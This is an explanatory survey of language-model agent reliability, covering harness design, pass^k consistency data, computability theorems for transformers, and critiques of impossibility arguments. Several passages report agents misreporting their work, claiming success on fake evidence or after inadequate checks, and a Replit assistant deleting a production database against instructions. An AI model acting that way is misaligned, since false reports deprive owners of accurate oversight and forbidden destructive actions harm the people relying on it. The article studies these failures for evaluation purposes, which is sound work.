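# Can language model agents reliably manage their own tasks and operate computer systems?

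## What an agent is and what counts as reliable

A language model agent is a program that carries out tasks by using a language model to choose its actions. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. Software called the harness runs the commands the model writes, returns the results as text and prompts the model for the next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. They edit files, run tests, install packages and repair servers, sometimes for hours with nobody watching, and they decide when the work is done.

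Researchers disagree about how far to trust a language model agent with a task or a computer. Computability and complexity theory study what programs can do and how much time and memory they need. Some researchers conclude from limits proven in these fields that no agent can ever be reliable. Benchmarks (fixed collections of tasks with a method of scoring) show agents completing long and difficult jobs, but also failing at jobs they completed earlier. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "reliable", which can mean at least four different things.

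### One job through the loop

Suppose the owner of a small website types, "The web server returns errors; fix it." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the Codex harness puts before this sentence: standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a description of which folders it may write to, and the current working directory. The model reads all this and produces either a request to use a tool or a final message to the user.

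Here it requests a tool, a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that prints the end of the server's error log. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the text. The log shows that the web server cannot reach the application behind it. The model reads the longer text and requests the application's status, which is "stopped", with an error saying that no space is left on the disk. A third command finds forty gigabytes of old log files. The model then requests commands to delete them, restart the application and fetch the home page, one after another. The page loads. The model writes a message reporting that the disk was full, the old logs are gone and the site works again. The loop ends because this message contains no tool request.

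The loop can end without any test of that last claim. According to *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's manual for its agent software, the software labels a run that ends this way `success`, which means only that the model finished normally, without crashing or hitting a limit. In the example, the site is up, but the agent never set the system to clear old logs automatically, so the disk will fill again in a few weeks. Whether the job is done depends on what the owner meant by "fix it". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for this reason. An agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

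The model diagnosed the problem, chose the commands and decided when to stop. The harness did the rest, and much of an agent's behavior depends on how the harness does its part.

A harness can use permissions to let some commands run automatically, block others and hold the rest until a person approves them. The owner in the example might allow any command that reads and require approval for any that deletes. When the harness refuses a command, the model receives the refusal as the command's result. According to Anthropic, the model then usually tries another way or reports that it could not proceed.

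The harness also manages the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can read at one step. Every command and every output adds to that text, and a single run can include hundreds of commands. When the text nears the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. An instruction such as "Don't touch the customer database", typed once at the start, could be lost this way, so the company advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts again at every step.

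A harness can also impose step limits, which stop a run when it reaches a cap on time, money or number of actions. Anthropic's software sets no cap on turns or spending unless the developer adds one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design for restarts that keeps the session log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last recorded event. The log restores the job's history but does not undo a half-finished command on a live server.

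Some parts of a harness exist only to make up for a particular model's weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the end of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added resets. The later Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, which made the resets useless. A score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and a finding about one pairing may not hold for another.

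### Managing a task and operating a machine

The web-server job required two abilities that are easy to confuse, managing the task and operating the machine. Managing the task means planning, remembering what is finished and what remains, checking the result, and stopping at the right moment. Operating the machine means knowing which files, packages, services and permissions matter, and changing them without breaking anything else.

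*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through text commands, lists seven competences. Keeping track of the state of the work, verifying progress and recovering from failure are part of managing a task. Writing correct commands, maintaining services and dependencies, and controlling side effects are part of operating a machine. Interpreting output is part of both. Bin and colleagues rightly stress that the seven depend on one another in practice. For example, an agent cannot recover from a failure that it misread in a log.

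Still, an agent can operate a computer competently without managing its task reliably. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes to a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The commands worked, but the agent had uploaded to a new branch (a separate line of versions) in the main project. The change under review tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy, so the requested delivery had not happened.

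The distinction also matters for theory, because different theorems apply to different parts of the job. For example, results about whether programs finish apply to stopping, and results about search apply to planning.

### What the theorems are about

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program answers it correctly for every possible input, and undecidable otherwise. Whether a program has more than ten lines is decidable, because another program can count the lines. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running.

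That definition concerns whether a single method can be right for every possible input. Any one program either finishes or doesn't, and a person or a machine may well find out which, but no single method can get all programs right. A program can still be right often and report when it can't decide. *Computability Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Loyola Marymount University, gives the example of static analyzers, tools that look for faults in a program's text. Programmers use them every day, although they raise some false alarms, miss some real faults and sometimes return what amounts to an "I don't know".

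Complexity theory deals with questions that a program can answer, and asks at what cost. Three terms recur:

- P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Example: putting software packages in an order such that each one comes after the packages it needs.
- NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Example: choosing versions of many packages so that no two of them conflict.
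- PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Example: deciding whether a sliding-block puzzle has any solution, where the board is small but the shortest solution may take an enormous number of moves.

Showing that a problem is in P or PSPACE limits how hard it can be, while "NP-hard" means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem is in P, but no one has proved it.

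Both kinds of theory mostly produce worst-case limits. These theorems establish that some inputs defeat every program of a given kind, but not how common those inputs are. For example, every exact method for choosing compatible package versions is generally believed to take impractically long on some sets of packages. Yet the installers on ordinary computers settle real cases in seconds, because real collections of packages rarely resemble the contrived hard ones.

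The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that agents must fail. An argument for that must also show either that the jobs people actually give agents resemble the bad inputs, or that an agent has to be right about all inputs at once. If neither is true, an agent can still fix the web server even though the theorem holds.

### Four parts of reliability

Most published scores are pass rates. The pass rate is the share of single attempts that succeed, as judged by a test, a proof checker, a second model or a person. It doesn't measure whether the agent will succeed again on the same job, whether it will detect its own failures, or how bad a failure can get, all of which matter to someone about to leave an agent alone with a server.

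Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide the subject somewhat differently. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they measure consistency, robustness (stable performance when the wording of a request or the format of the data changes), predictability and safety. They leave out the pass rate because they regard it as a measure of capability, and a weak system can be highly reliable within its narrow range. That is sensible for studying the other properties in isolation, but deciding whether to use an agent requires the pass rate too. Their measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed, so an agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1.

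The second part, the same result on repeated attempts, has its own measure. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, introduced the all-k success rate, usually written pass^k: the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is a much easier thing to achieve.)

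Agents with the same 90% pass rate can differ in how often they succeed five times in a row on the same task. If an agent has a 90% chance on every task and its attempts are independent, its all-five success rate is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, the rate is 90%. Mixed cases land in between. If half the tasks succeed every time and the other half 80% of the time, the rate is 66%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when the chance of success varies with some condition that the attempts share, such as the difficulty of the task, the rate of success on all k attempts is never lower than the independent figure.

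Retrying nearly always works for the first agent, provided there is a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. For the second, retrying wastes money, but its owner can learn which jobs it cannot do and give them to someone else.

In tests, agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent ten times on 500 software repair tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeated desktop tasks three times. The table compares some of their results with the figure expected if runs were independent, which is the pass rate raised to the power k.

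| Model and type of task | Pass rate | k | All-k rate if independent, same chance on every task | All-k rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, software repair | 63.5% | 5 | 10% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview, software repair | 34.4% | 5 | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, desktop | 70.2% | 3 | 35% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5, desktop | 57.6% | 3 | 19% | 45.4% |

None of these models is at the frontier of late 2026, so the levels are out of date. But every measured figure is far above what it would be if attempts were independent, which means that much of the failure is concentrated in particular tasks. The common shortcut of multiplying a pass rate by itself, which Anthropic uses to turn 75% into 42% over three attempts, can therefore badly understate how consistent an agent is.

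Some inconsistency remains in all four rows, and it has more than one cause. Models usually pick their words partly at random, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs still differed with that randomness set to zero, because of small numerical differences in how the hardware and software carry out the computation. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. Unclear instructions also contribute. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to make the criteria for success explicit, GPT-5's all-three rate rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

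The third part of reliability is that an agent knows when it has failed. If it reports that it could not restart an application, its owner loses some time, but if it reports success while the server is still down, the owner may lose a day's orders before anyone looks. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which examines the runs of command-line coding agents, found that in 26% of failed runs the agent claimed results or completion on fake evidence, starting at about the point where the run could no longer recover. False reports of success also often come from poor checking. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) had agents extend their own code through chains of 5 to 15 requests, and found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that both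 Anthropic and OpenAI now track false claims of success in the safety documents they publish with new models.

Asking an agent how confident it is helps only partly. Rabanser and colleagues had agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, rate their confidence after each task. The newer models were better calibrated, so tasks they rated at 80% confidence succeeded closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, they were not noticeably better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some of the newest were worse. An owner needs that difference in confidence to know which runs to inspect.

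The last part of reliability is limiting the damage from failures. A pass rate counts a run that leaves the web server broken the same as one that deletes the customer database. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They score safety by combining the probability of breaking a rule with the severity of the harm. They keep that score out of their overall average because an agent that does something catastrophic 1% of the time but otherwise behaves well would look fine in an average.

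The damage from an agent's mistake depends on the harness and the machine as much as on the model. A mistaken delete command does no harm if the harness blocks it, little harm if the files can be restored from a recent backup, and serious harm otherwise. The damage also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

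## What a model can compute alone and with tools and files

Theorems about the computing power of language models describe three different systems: a model producing one token, a model that writes out its working, and an agent that can also store and change files. This difference explains most of the apparent conflict between theorems that say a model is weaker than an ordinary program and those that say it can do anything a program can. The proven power grows from one system to the next, but every result depends on assumptions about how precisely the model calculates and how much text it can read.

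### One pass through the model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists then go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention scores the earlier positions in the text for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to combine the information at those positions. Each pass through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token.

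A longer text gives each layer more to do but doesn't add layers, so a model with 100 layers has 100 stages whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand. Theorists therefore compare a forward pass to a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each compute one simple function of some bits. The relevant class, TC0, contains the yes-no questions that circuits of constant depth can answer with a number of gates polynomial in the input's length. Each gate in these circuits computes "and", "or", "not" or "majority" (whether more than half of its inputs are 1).

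One forward pass cannot solve any problem outside TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof, which replaces each operation inside a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit's depth is fixed too. The circuit needs majority gates because attention averages over many positions.

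The proof assumes that the model calculates with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. If the number of bits is fixed, a pass can compute only what AC0 circuits can. AC0 is the same class without majority gates, and its circuits provably cannot tell whether a long row of bits contains more 1s than 0s.

TC0 includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, but it seems to exclude work in which each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone reads out a long list of swaps. Nobody has found TC0 circuits that locate the ball for lists of any length, and most complexity theorists believe that none exist, though this is unproven. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still described whether TC0 equals P as an open question. The common claim that a single pass "cannot" do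 step-by-step work is therefore a well-supported conjecture, not a theorem like Turing's result about whether programs finish.

An agent does a job over many passes through the model, one for each token the model writes. Even the short repair of a web server in the previous section took hundreds of passes. Some published arguments that agents must fail start instead from limits on a single pass.

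### Why written working adds power

A model that writes a chain of thought runs one pass per token, and each pass can read the tokens written before it. In the cup problem, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. It then needs only the last position and the next swap to work out the new position, which a fixed number of layers can do easily.

The general argument uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, a current state, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in the table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A Turing machine can compute anything that a program can.

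A transformer has no tape, but it can simulate a Turing machine by keeping a log from which it can reconstruct the tape. Each token it writes records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the move. Earlier entries never change. To find the symbol now under the head, the model adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol written at that step. For example, if the head starts on cell 0 and moves right, right and left, it is now on cell 1. It was last there at step 2, so the cell holds the symbol written at step 2.

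Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) used this idea in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* to relate the number of steps a model writes to what it can compute. With a polynomial number of steps, the model can answer exactly the questions in P. It can answer all of them because the written steps let it imitate any Turing machine that finishes in polynomial time. Questions outside P are beyond it because polynomially many passes, each taking polynomial time, still take polynomial time in total.

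The result assumes that precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length and that every pass can read the entire text so far. It also assumes a simplified attention that averages equally over the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models use a smoother weighting called softmax. The table gives the results for different amounts of writing, as stated by Kolaitis and Sengupta, and by Merrill and Sabharwal. All four rows assume logarithmic precision. A regular language, in the second row, is a yes-no question that a finite-state machine (one with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory) can answer, such as whether a text contains an even number of commas.

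| Tokens written for an input of length n | Attention | What the model can decide |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Softmax | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About n | Averaging | Every regular language, but nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Averaging | Exactly P |
| Unlimited | Softmax | Anything a Turing machine can |

In theory, writing out a few words of working adds almost nothing to what a model can compute, unless the working grows at least in proportion to the size of the problem.

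In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) obtained a related result for constant precision. Their model simulates a circuit, using about one token per gate. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve the problems in P/poly, a class larger than P because it allows a different circuit for each input length. The model may also differ for each input length, which matters a great deal for whether transformers are Turing complete.

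Keeping a full log is wasteful because the text grows with the running time, even when the computation needs little memory. The sliding-block puzzle in the previous section is an extreme case, since its board is small but its solutions are long. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) reviews constructions that avoid this problem by dropping old text from the context window. The window then only has to be about as large as the memory the computation needs, however long the computation runs.

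Their own construction uses looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times before each token. Looping L times cuts both the number of written tokens and the window size by a factor of L, without changing the total work or the total amount of stored data. So the length of a chain of thought doesn't necessarily show how much step-by-step computation a model has done.

### Whether transformers are Turing complete

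A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a program can, given enough time and memory. Several papers since 2021 have proved that transformers are Turing complete. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete.

Both are right, because in the positive results something grows with the input. In the earliest proofs, the precision of the arithmetic grows. In some later ones, the precision is constant but the context window grows with the memory the computation needs. Others use a different transformer for each input length. Qiao and colleagues allow none of this. They require one model with fixed precision to handle inputs of every length, although it may write any amount of intermediate working.

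Their proof is easiest to follow on the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1. Transformers of the common type they study encode the distance between tokens as angles. Because the numbers are rounded, the angles eventually repeat, so distances that differ by some fixed amount C have the same encoding. Attention also fails, because each position's weight is its share of a total over all positions. If the model keeps q decimal places, more than 10^(2q) identical-looking positions push this total past the largest number the model can represent, and all the weights become zero. Beyond some length, adding another C copies of "+ 1" changes nothing in the model's calculations. The model therefore writes the same working and the same answer for two sums with different totals, so at least one answer is wrong.

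With six decimal places, the proof needs more than a trillion repetitions, while real context windows hold at most a few million tokens. The theorem answers a question about idealized models, but it doesn't explain why real models get sums of a few dozen terms wrong.

Unlimited precision may not overcome a single model's limits either. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one earlier token in an input of length n changes the model's final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound shrinks toward zero as the input grows. But changing a single digit in a sum changes the answer, so the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong tokens must also shrink toward zero, and a model that picks its tokens partly at random will often pick the wrong one. Whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing complete without such conditions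 remains open.

### An agent that works as a Turing machine

The same paper proves that an agent built from finite-precision transformers is Turing complete. The agent has a decision model, an execution model, a memory that holds text, and a few simple tools. The memory contains the tape of a Turing machine, with the machine's current state written between two markers just before the cell under the head. The agent then repeats a cycle:

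1. The decision model reads the memory and looks for the symbol that means "halt". If it is there, the loop ends, and a tool strips out the markers and returns the tape as the answer.
2. Otherwise, a search tool cuts out the short stretch around the markers, which consists of the cell to the left, the state and the current cell.
3. The execution model applies the rule for that state and symbol, and writes the stretch as it should look one step later.
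4. A replacement tool puts the new stretch back into the memory.

The tools only find and replace text, so all of the machine's rules are in the execution model. If the Turing machine takes t steps, the agent runs the decision step at most t + 1 times. One transformer can fill both roles if an extra input symbol specifies which one to use. One agent is enough for all programs because some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape.

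This construction is compatible with the negative theorem because the growth is in the memory's text, which the agent can overwrite. The execution model receives only a few symbols, however long the tape is. The decision model receives the whole memory, but it only has to detect whether one particular symbol is present.

### Transcripts that only grow

Many agents have no memory apart from their conversation, which they add to but never change. Salishev (2026), in *Transcript-Managed Transformers*, asks how much such an agent can compute if it can read only the most recent part. In this model, a transcript is made up of text blocks of limited size. At each step, the agent reads a fixed number of the newest blocks and then adds at most one block. Older blocks stay in the transcript, but the agent can't read them again.

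Such an agent is only a finite-state machine, because its next step depends on its internal state and the visible blocks, and these have finitely many combinations. Nothing outside the visible part can influence it again. Adding more agents does not remove this limit, provided that their number is fixed and they can only append text, pass it on and copy what is visible, since finitely many finite-state machines together still have finitely many states. Replacing old text with a bounded summary does not remove it either, and neither does letting the agents look things up in a document collection that they cannot change.

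A finite-state machine cannot check whether brackets match when they can be nested to any depth, because it eventually runs out of states to keep count. Salishev concludes from this that agents that are finite-state machines cannot accurately parse any general programming language. Because the number of states is finite, a run that makes no random choices and never stops must also eventually repeat itself forever.

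These conclusions are correct for unlimited inputs but barely matter for real ones. The constructions that Zhou and Lu review show that a window of a million tokens is enough to carry out any computation whose working memory roughly fits inside it. Programs written by people rarely nest brackets more than a few dozen deep. The theorem about repetition also doesn't explain why a deployed agent sometimes gets stuck in a loop, such as trying the same failing command ten times in a row, although Salishev connects the two. The theorem guarantees a repeat only within a number of steps that no agent will reach, because a window of a million tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10 to the power of five million possible states.

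The more useful half of the paper shows that a small change gets the agent past this limit. If the agent can also delete the newest block of its transcript, an older block comes back into view, and the transcript works as a stack, in which only the top item is within reach. The agent can then match brackets by adding a block for each opening bracket and deleting one for each closing bracket. More generally, an agent with one such transcript can recognize exactly the deterministic context-free languages, which underlie much of the theory of parsing programming languages.

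An agent with two such transcripts is Turing complete. One transcript holds the part of the Turing machine's tape to the left of the head, with the nearest cell on top, and the other holds the current cell and everything to its right. To move the head, the agent deletes a block from one transcript and adds a block to the other. Each step of the Turing machine takes only a constant number of agent steps. The two transcripts may belong to one agent or to two agents under a common controller.

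### What a file system adds

By the paper's own terms, the finite-state result does not apply to agents that can write files, although Salishev writes that it applies directly to most deployed systems. The theorem excludes any store of unlimited size that an agent can update and later read back exactly, and an agent with a shell has such a store, limited only by the disk. The agent can treat two files as two stacks, since one command adds a line to a file and another deletes its last line. It can also use a single file as a tape by reading and replacing lines by number. Either way, the context window needs to hold only the current state, the current line and perhaps a line number.

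*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) draws nearly the same boundary. A model with a finite context is a finite-state machine. An agent that breaks a task into nested subtasks but never rewrites earlier results has the power of a machine with one stack. An agent becomes Turing complete if it can either rewrite its memory or look up any of its earlier results by an exact reference.

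Memory also affects speed. Viriyasuthee considers a job of N steps in which each step needs the results of all the earlier ones, and the agent can pass only short answers between subtasks. With rewritable memory, the job takes on the order of N² operations. An agent that cannot look up earlier results must recompute them every time it needs them, which takes at least 2^(N−1) operations. For 30 steps, that means roughly a thousand operations with memory and more than 500 million without it. A file of intermediate results can therefore make a job feasible that the agent could otherwise finish only in principle.

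A real disk is finite, so an agent with a disk is technically also a finite-state machine, as is every laptop. A one-terabyte disk has 2 to the power of eight trillion possible states, and being finite does not stop laptops from running programs. An agent can compute whatever other software on the same machine can, up to the size of its disk.

In practice, agents get this power more simply than any of the proofs describe. They write a program and run it, and the processor carries out the steps. These agents are also subject to the limits of all programs, including the fact that no general method can determine whether any given program will finish.

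### Being able to represent a procedure and having learned it

All the positive results above show that some setting of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would carry out a procedure, but not that training finds such a setting. Merrill and Sabharwal write that they studied expressive power and not learnability, and Zhou and Lu make no claims about learning. Qiao and colleagues chose the weights in their construction by hand.

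There are reasons to expect a gap. Salishev cites evidence that training pushes transformers toward simple functions, whose output changes little when one part of the input changes. In exact procedures, such a change often alters the output a lot, as the example of the long sum shows. The paper also reviews earlier experiments in which neural networks were trained to operate an attached stack or tape, and what they learned carried over only partly to longer inputs.

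Qiao and colleagues tested their agent design on three ordinary trained models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air. They generated 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators each. In one setting, the model received the whole expression and had to answer in a single response of up to 1,024 tokens, including any working. In the other, the same model worked as an agent. One call chose the next operator, a second call computed that single operation, and ordinary software put the result back into the expression. For 15/5 + 19/3, the agent reduced 15/5 to 3, left 19/3 as a fraction, and then added the two to get 28/3. The software did no arithmetic and did not indicate whether a step was correct.

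On expressions with 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. On short expressions it was sometimes no better than the single response, or even worse. For GLM, the paper breaks down the failures over all lengths:

| GLM4.5-air, 1,300 expressions | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
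| Cut-off or badly formatted output | 11 | 90 |

Consistent with the theory, the loop and the memory removed almost two thirds of the mathematical errors. The single model's poor result does not seem to come from running out of space, since only 11 of its 352 failures were cut-off or malformed answers.

An agent that followed the procedure exactly would score 100%, but this one chose the wrong operator in 60 expressions and got a single operation wrong in another 66. A further 90 failed because the model ran out of tokens or broke the required format, which the proof assumes won't happen. The agent also stores each error in memory, which corrupts every later step. An expression with 30 operators takes 60 calls to the model, so if errors are independent, the agent must get each call right 99.8% of the time to solve 90% of such expressions. Even with eight attempts per expression, accuracy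 fell as expressions got longer.

All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones would make fewer errors per call. The experiment also makes the agent do calculations that agents usually delegate to code. With a shell, an agent could evaluate any of these expressions with one line of Python and would have to get only that line right. The more of a procedure the agent can turn into code, the less the model must follow by itself. An agent can turn nearly all of an arithmetic procedure into code, but in the web-server repair the model still had to decide which log to read and whether the old files were safe to delete. Theorems about computing power don't guarantee that it has learned to make such decisions well.

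## Published arguments that agents must fail

Some researchers argue that no training can make an agent dependable, because it is mathematically impossible for a language model to avoid all mistakes. Their two main arguments are based on comparing the number of operations a model performs with the number a task needs, and on constructing questions that every possible model answers wrongly. Both start from correct theorems, but neither shows that agents will fail at the jobs people actually give them.

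### Counting a model's operations

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, reason in three steps:

1. A model performs about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that.
3. A prompt can describe such a task, so a model that receives it cannot carry it out correctly.

The N² comes from attention, which compares every token with every other token. The number of operations depends only on the prompt's length. The small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on 17-token prompts, whether the prompt was a question about renewable energy or an algebra problem.

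Step 2 relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, the theorem is that programs with more time can solve more problems. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n², where n is the length of the input. The proof constructs such a problem using a program that reads the text of any other program, runs that other program on the same text for a limited number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. If the other program finishes within the limit, the two disagree on that text. So no program that fast can solve the same problem, although a program with somewhat more time can.

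The paper concludes in its Theorem 1 that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" if a prompt of N tokens includes a computational task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is less than N. Here, that complexity means that the number of steps grows at least as fast as n³. The paper adds that agents cannot check one another's work on such tasks either.

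In this theorem, "hallucinate" covers even a correct answer if the model reached it without properly carrying out the task. With that definition, no number of correct answers could count against the theorem. But the owner of a broken web server wants a working site and would not call a successful repair a hallucination.

### What the count leaves out

Step 1 is correct for reading the prompt, but the model then needs another pass for every token it writes. A model that reads N tokens and writes T more performs about (N + T)²·d operations by the paper's method of counting. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a response of 100,000, that is about a million times as many as for the prompt alone. The length of the prompt does not limit the length of the response. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model that writes polynomially many tokens can in principle solve any problem in P, including those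 that take n³ or n¹⁰ steps.

A user called hwayne on the programmers' forum Lobsters compared the mistake in *Hallucination Stations* to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

Work that an agent hands to a program doesn't count toward the model's N²·d either. A model can write a program in a few hundred tokens, and the program can run for a week.

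The paper's example of matrix multiplication does not exceed the paper's own bound. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. But the prompt has to contain the matrices, and unless they have a pattern that allows a shorter description, their 2n² entries take at least 2n² tokens. N² is therefore at least 4n⁴, which is always more than n³. For n = 100, the task takes a million multiplications, while the model performs at least 400 million times d operations just to process the prompt. The model may well get the product wrong, but not because it performs too few operations.

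The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problem takes n³ steps, and its proof constructs that problem specially. The theorem doesn't show that multiplying matrices takes n³ steps, and mathematicians have known faster methods since 1969.

Another of the paper's examples is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n. There are nᵏ such strings, so for large k no model, person or printer could write them all. Sikka and Sikka mistakenly extend the claim to calculating how many there are. That number is nᵏ, which for two tokens and strings of length 10 is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

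As worded, Theorem 1 covers a request to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, which takes eight multiplications. The time hierarchy theorem cannot support a claim that broad, because it concerns how work grows with input size and implies nothing about any single small prompt.

### The authors' replies and what survives

Sikka and Sikka anticipate the objection about written tokens by discussing reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They doubt that these models escape the limit, though they call this an intuition that they will analyze later. One reason they give is that each pass still does the same limited amount of work, and a single step of the task may need more. This reason fails because any computation divides into steps as small as those of a Turing machine, and a single pass can handle steps of that size.

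Their other reason is that reasoning budgets are far smaller than many complex tasks require. This is true for some tasks and budgets, but developers can raise a token budget, and Theorem 1 doesn't include one.

The paper also states that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This is hard to reconcile with a theorem that covers agents, because two models that pass text back and forth are doing much the same as one agent that reads its own earlier text.

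A narrower claim is true: a single response with a fixed token budget and no tools can involve only a limited amount of computation. The measurement above works out to about 6.4 billion operations per token for the small Llama model, so a 10,000-token response takes roughly 64 trillion, plus some extra for attention over the longer text. A one-sentence prompt can describe a task that needs more than that, such as applying a standard cryptographic scrambling function to a word a trillion times, for which nobody knows a shortcut. Viriyasuthee proves a related result, that a model whose response has a constant maximum size cannot work through every long job whose steps depend on earlier results. An agent with a shell could complete the scrambling task by writing a short program and waiting for it to finish.

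### The Illusion of Thinking

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment by researchers at Apple to show that reasoning models are also limited in practice. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make larger one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be together. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks. The models had to write out every move without tools, mostly within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analyzed 25 attempts per model at each size.

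Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that size, the models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm barely helped in either of the two puzzles where the researchers tried it.

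Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that 64,000 tokens, at about ten per move, can hold the solution for only 12 or 13 disks. The researchers had also counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

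Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible puzzles and the largest Hanoi puzzles, and the main result held. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before the model ran out of space. Most models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Randomness in the choice of tokens didn't explain the failures either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with randomness on and none with it off.

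Another explanation is that a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long solution. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would have a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. This accounts for part of the decline, but probably not all of it. If errors were equally likely at every move, a first error at around move 40 would suggest an error rate of about 2.5%. A model with that rate would solve the 31-move puzzle with five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so its errors apparently became more frequent as the puzzles grew.

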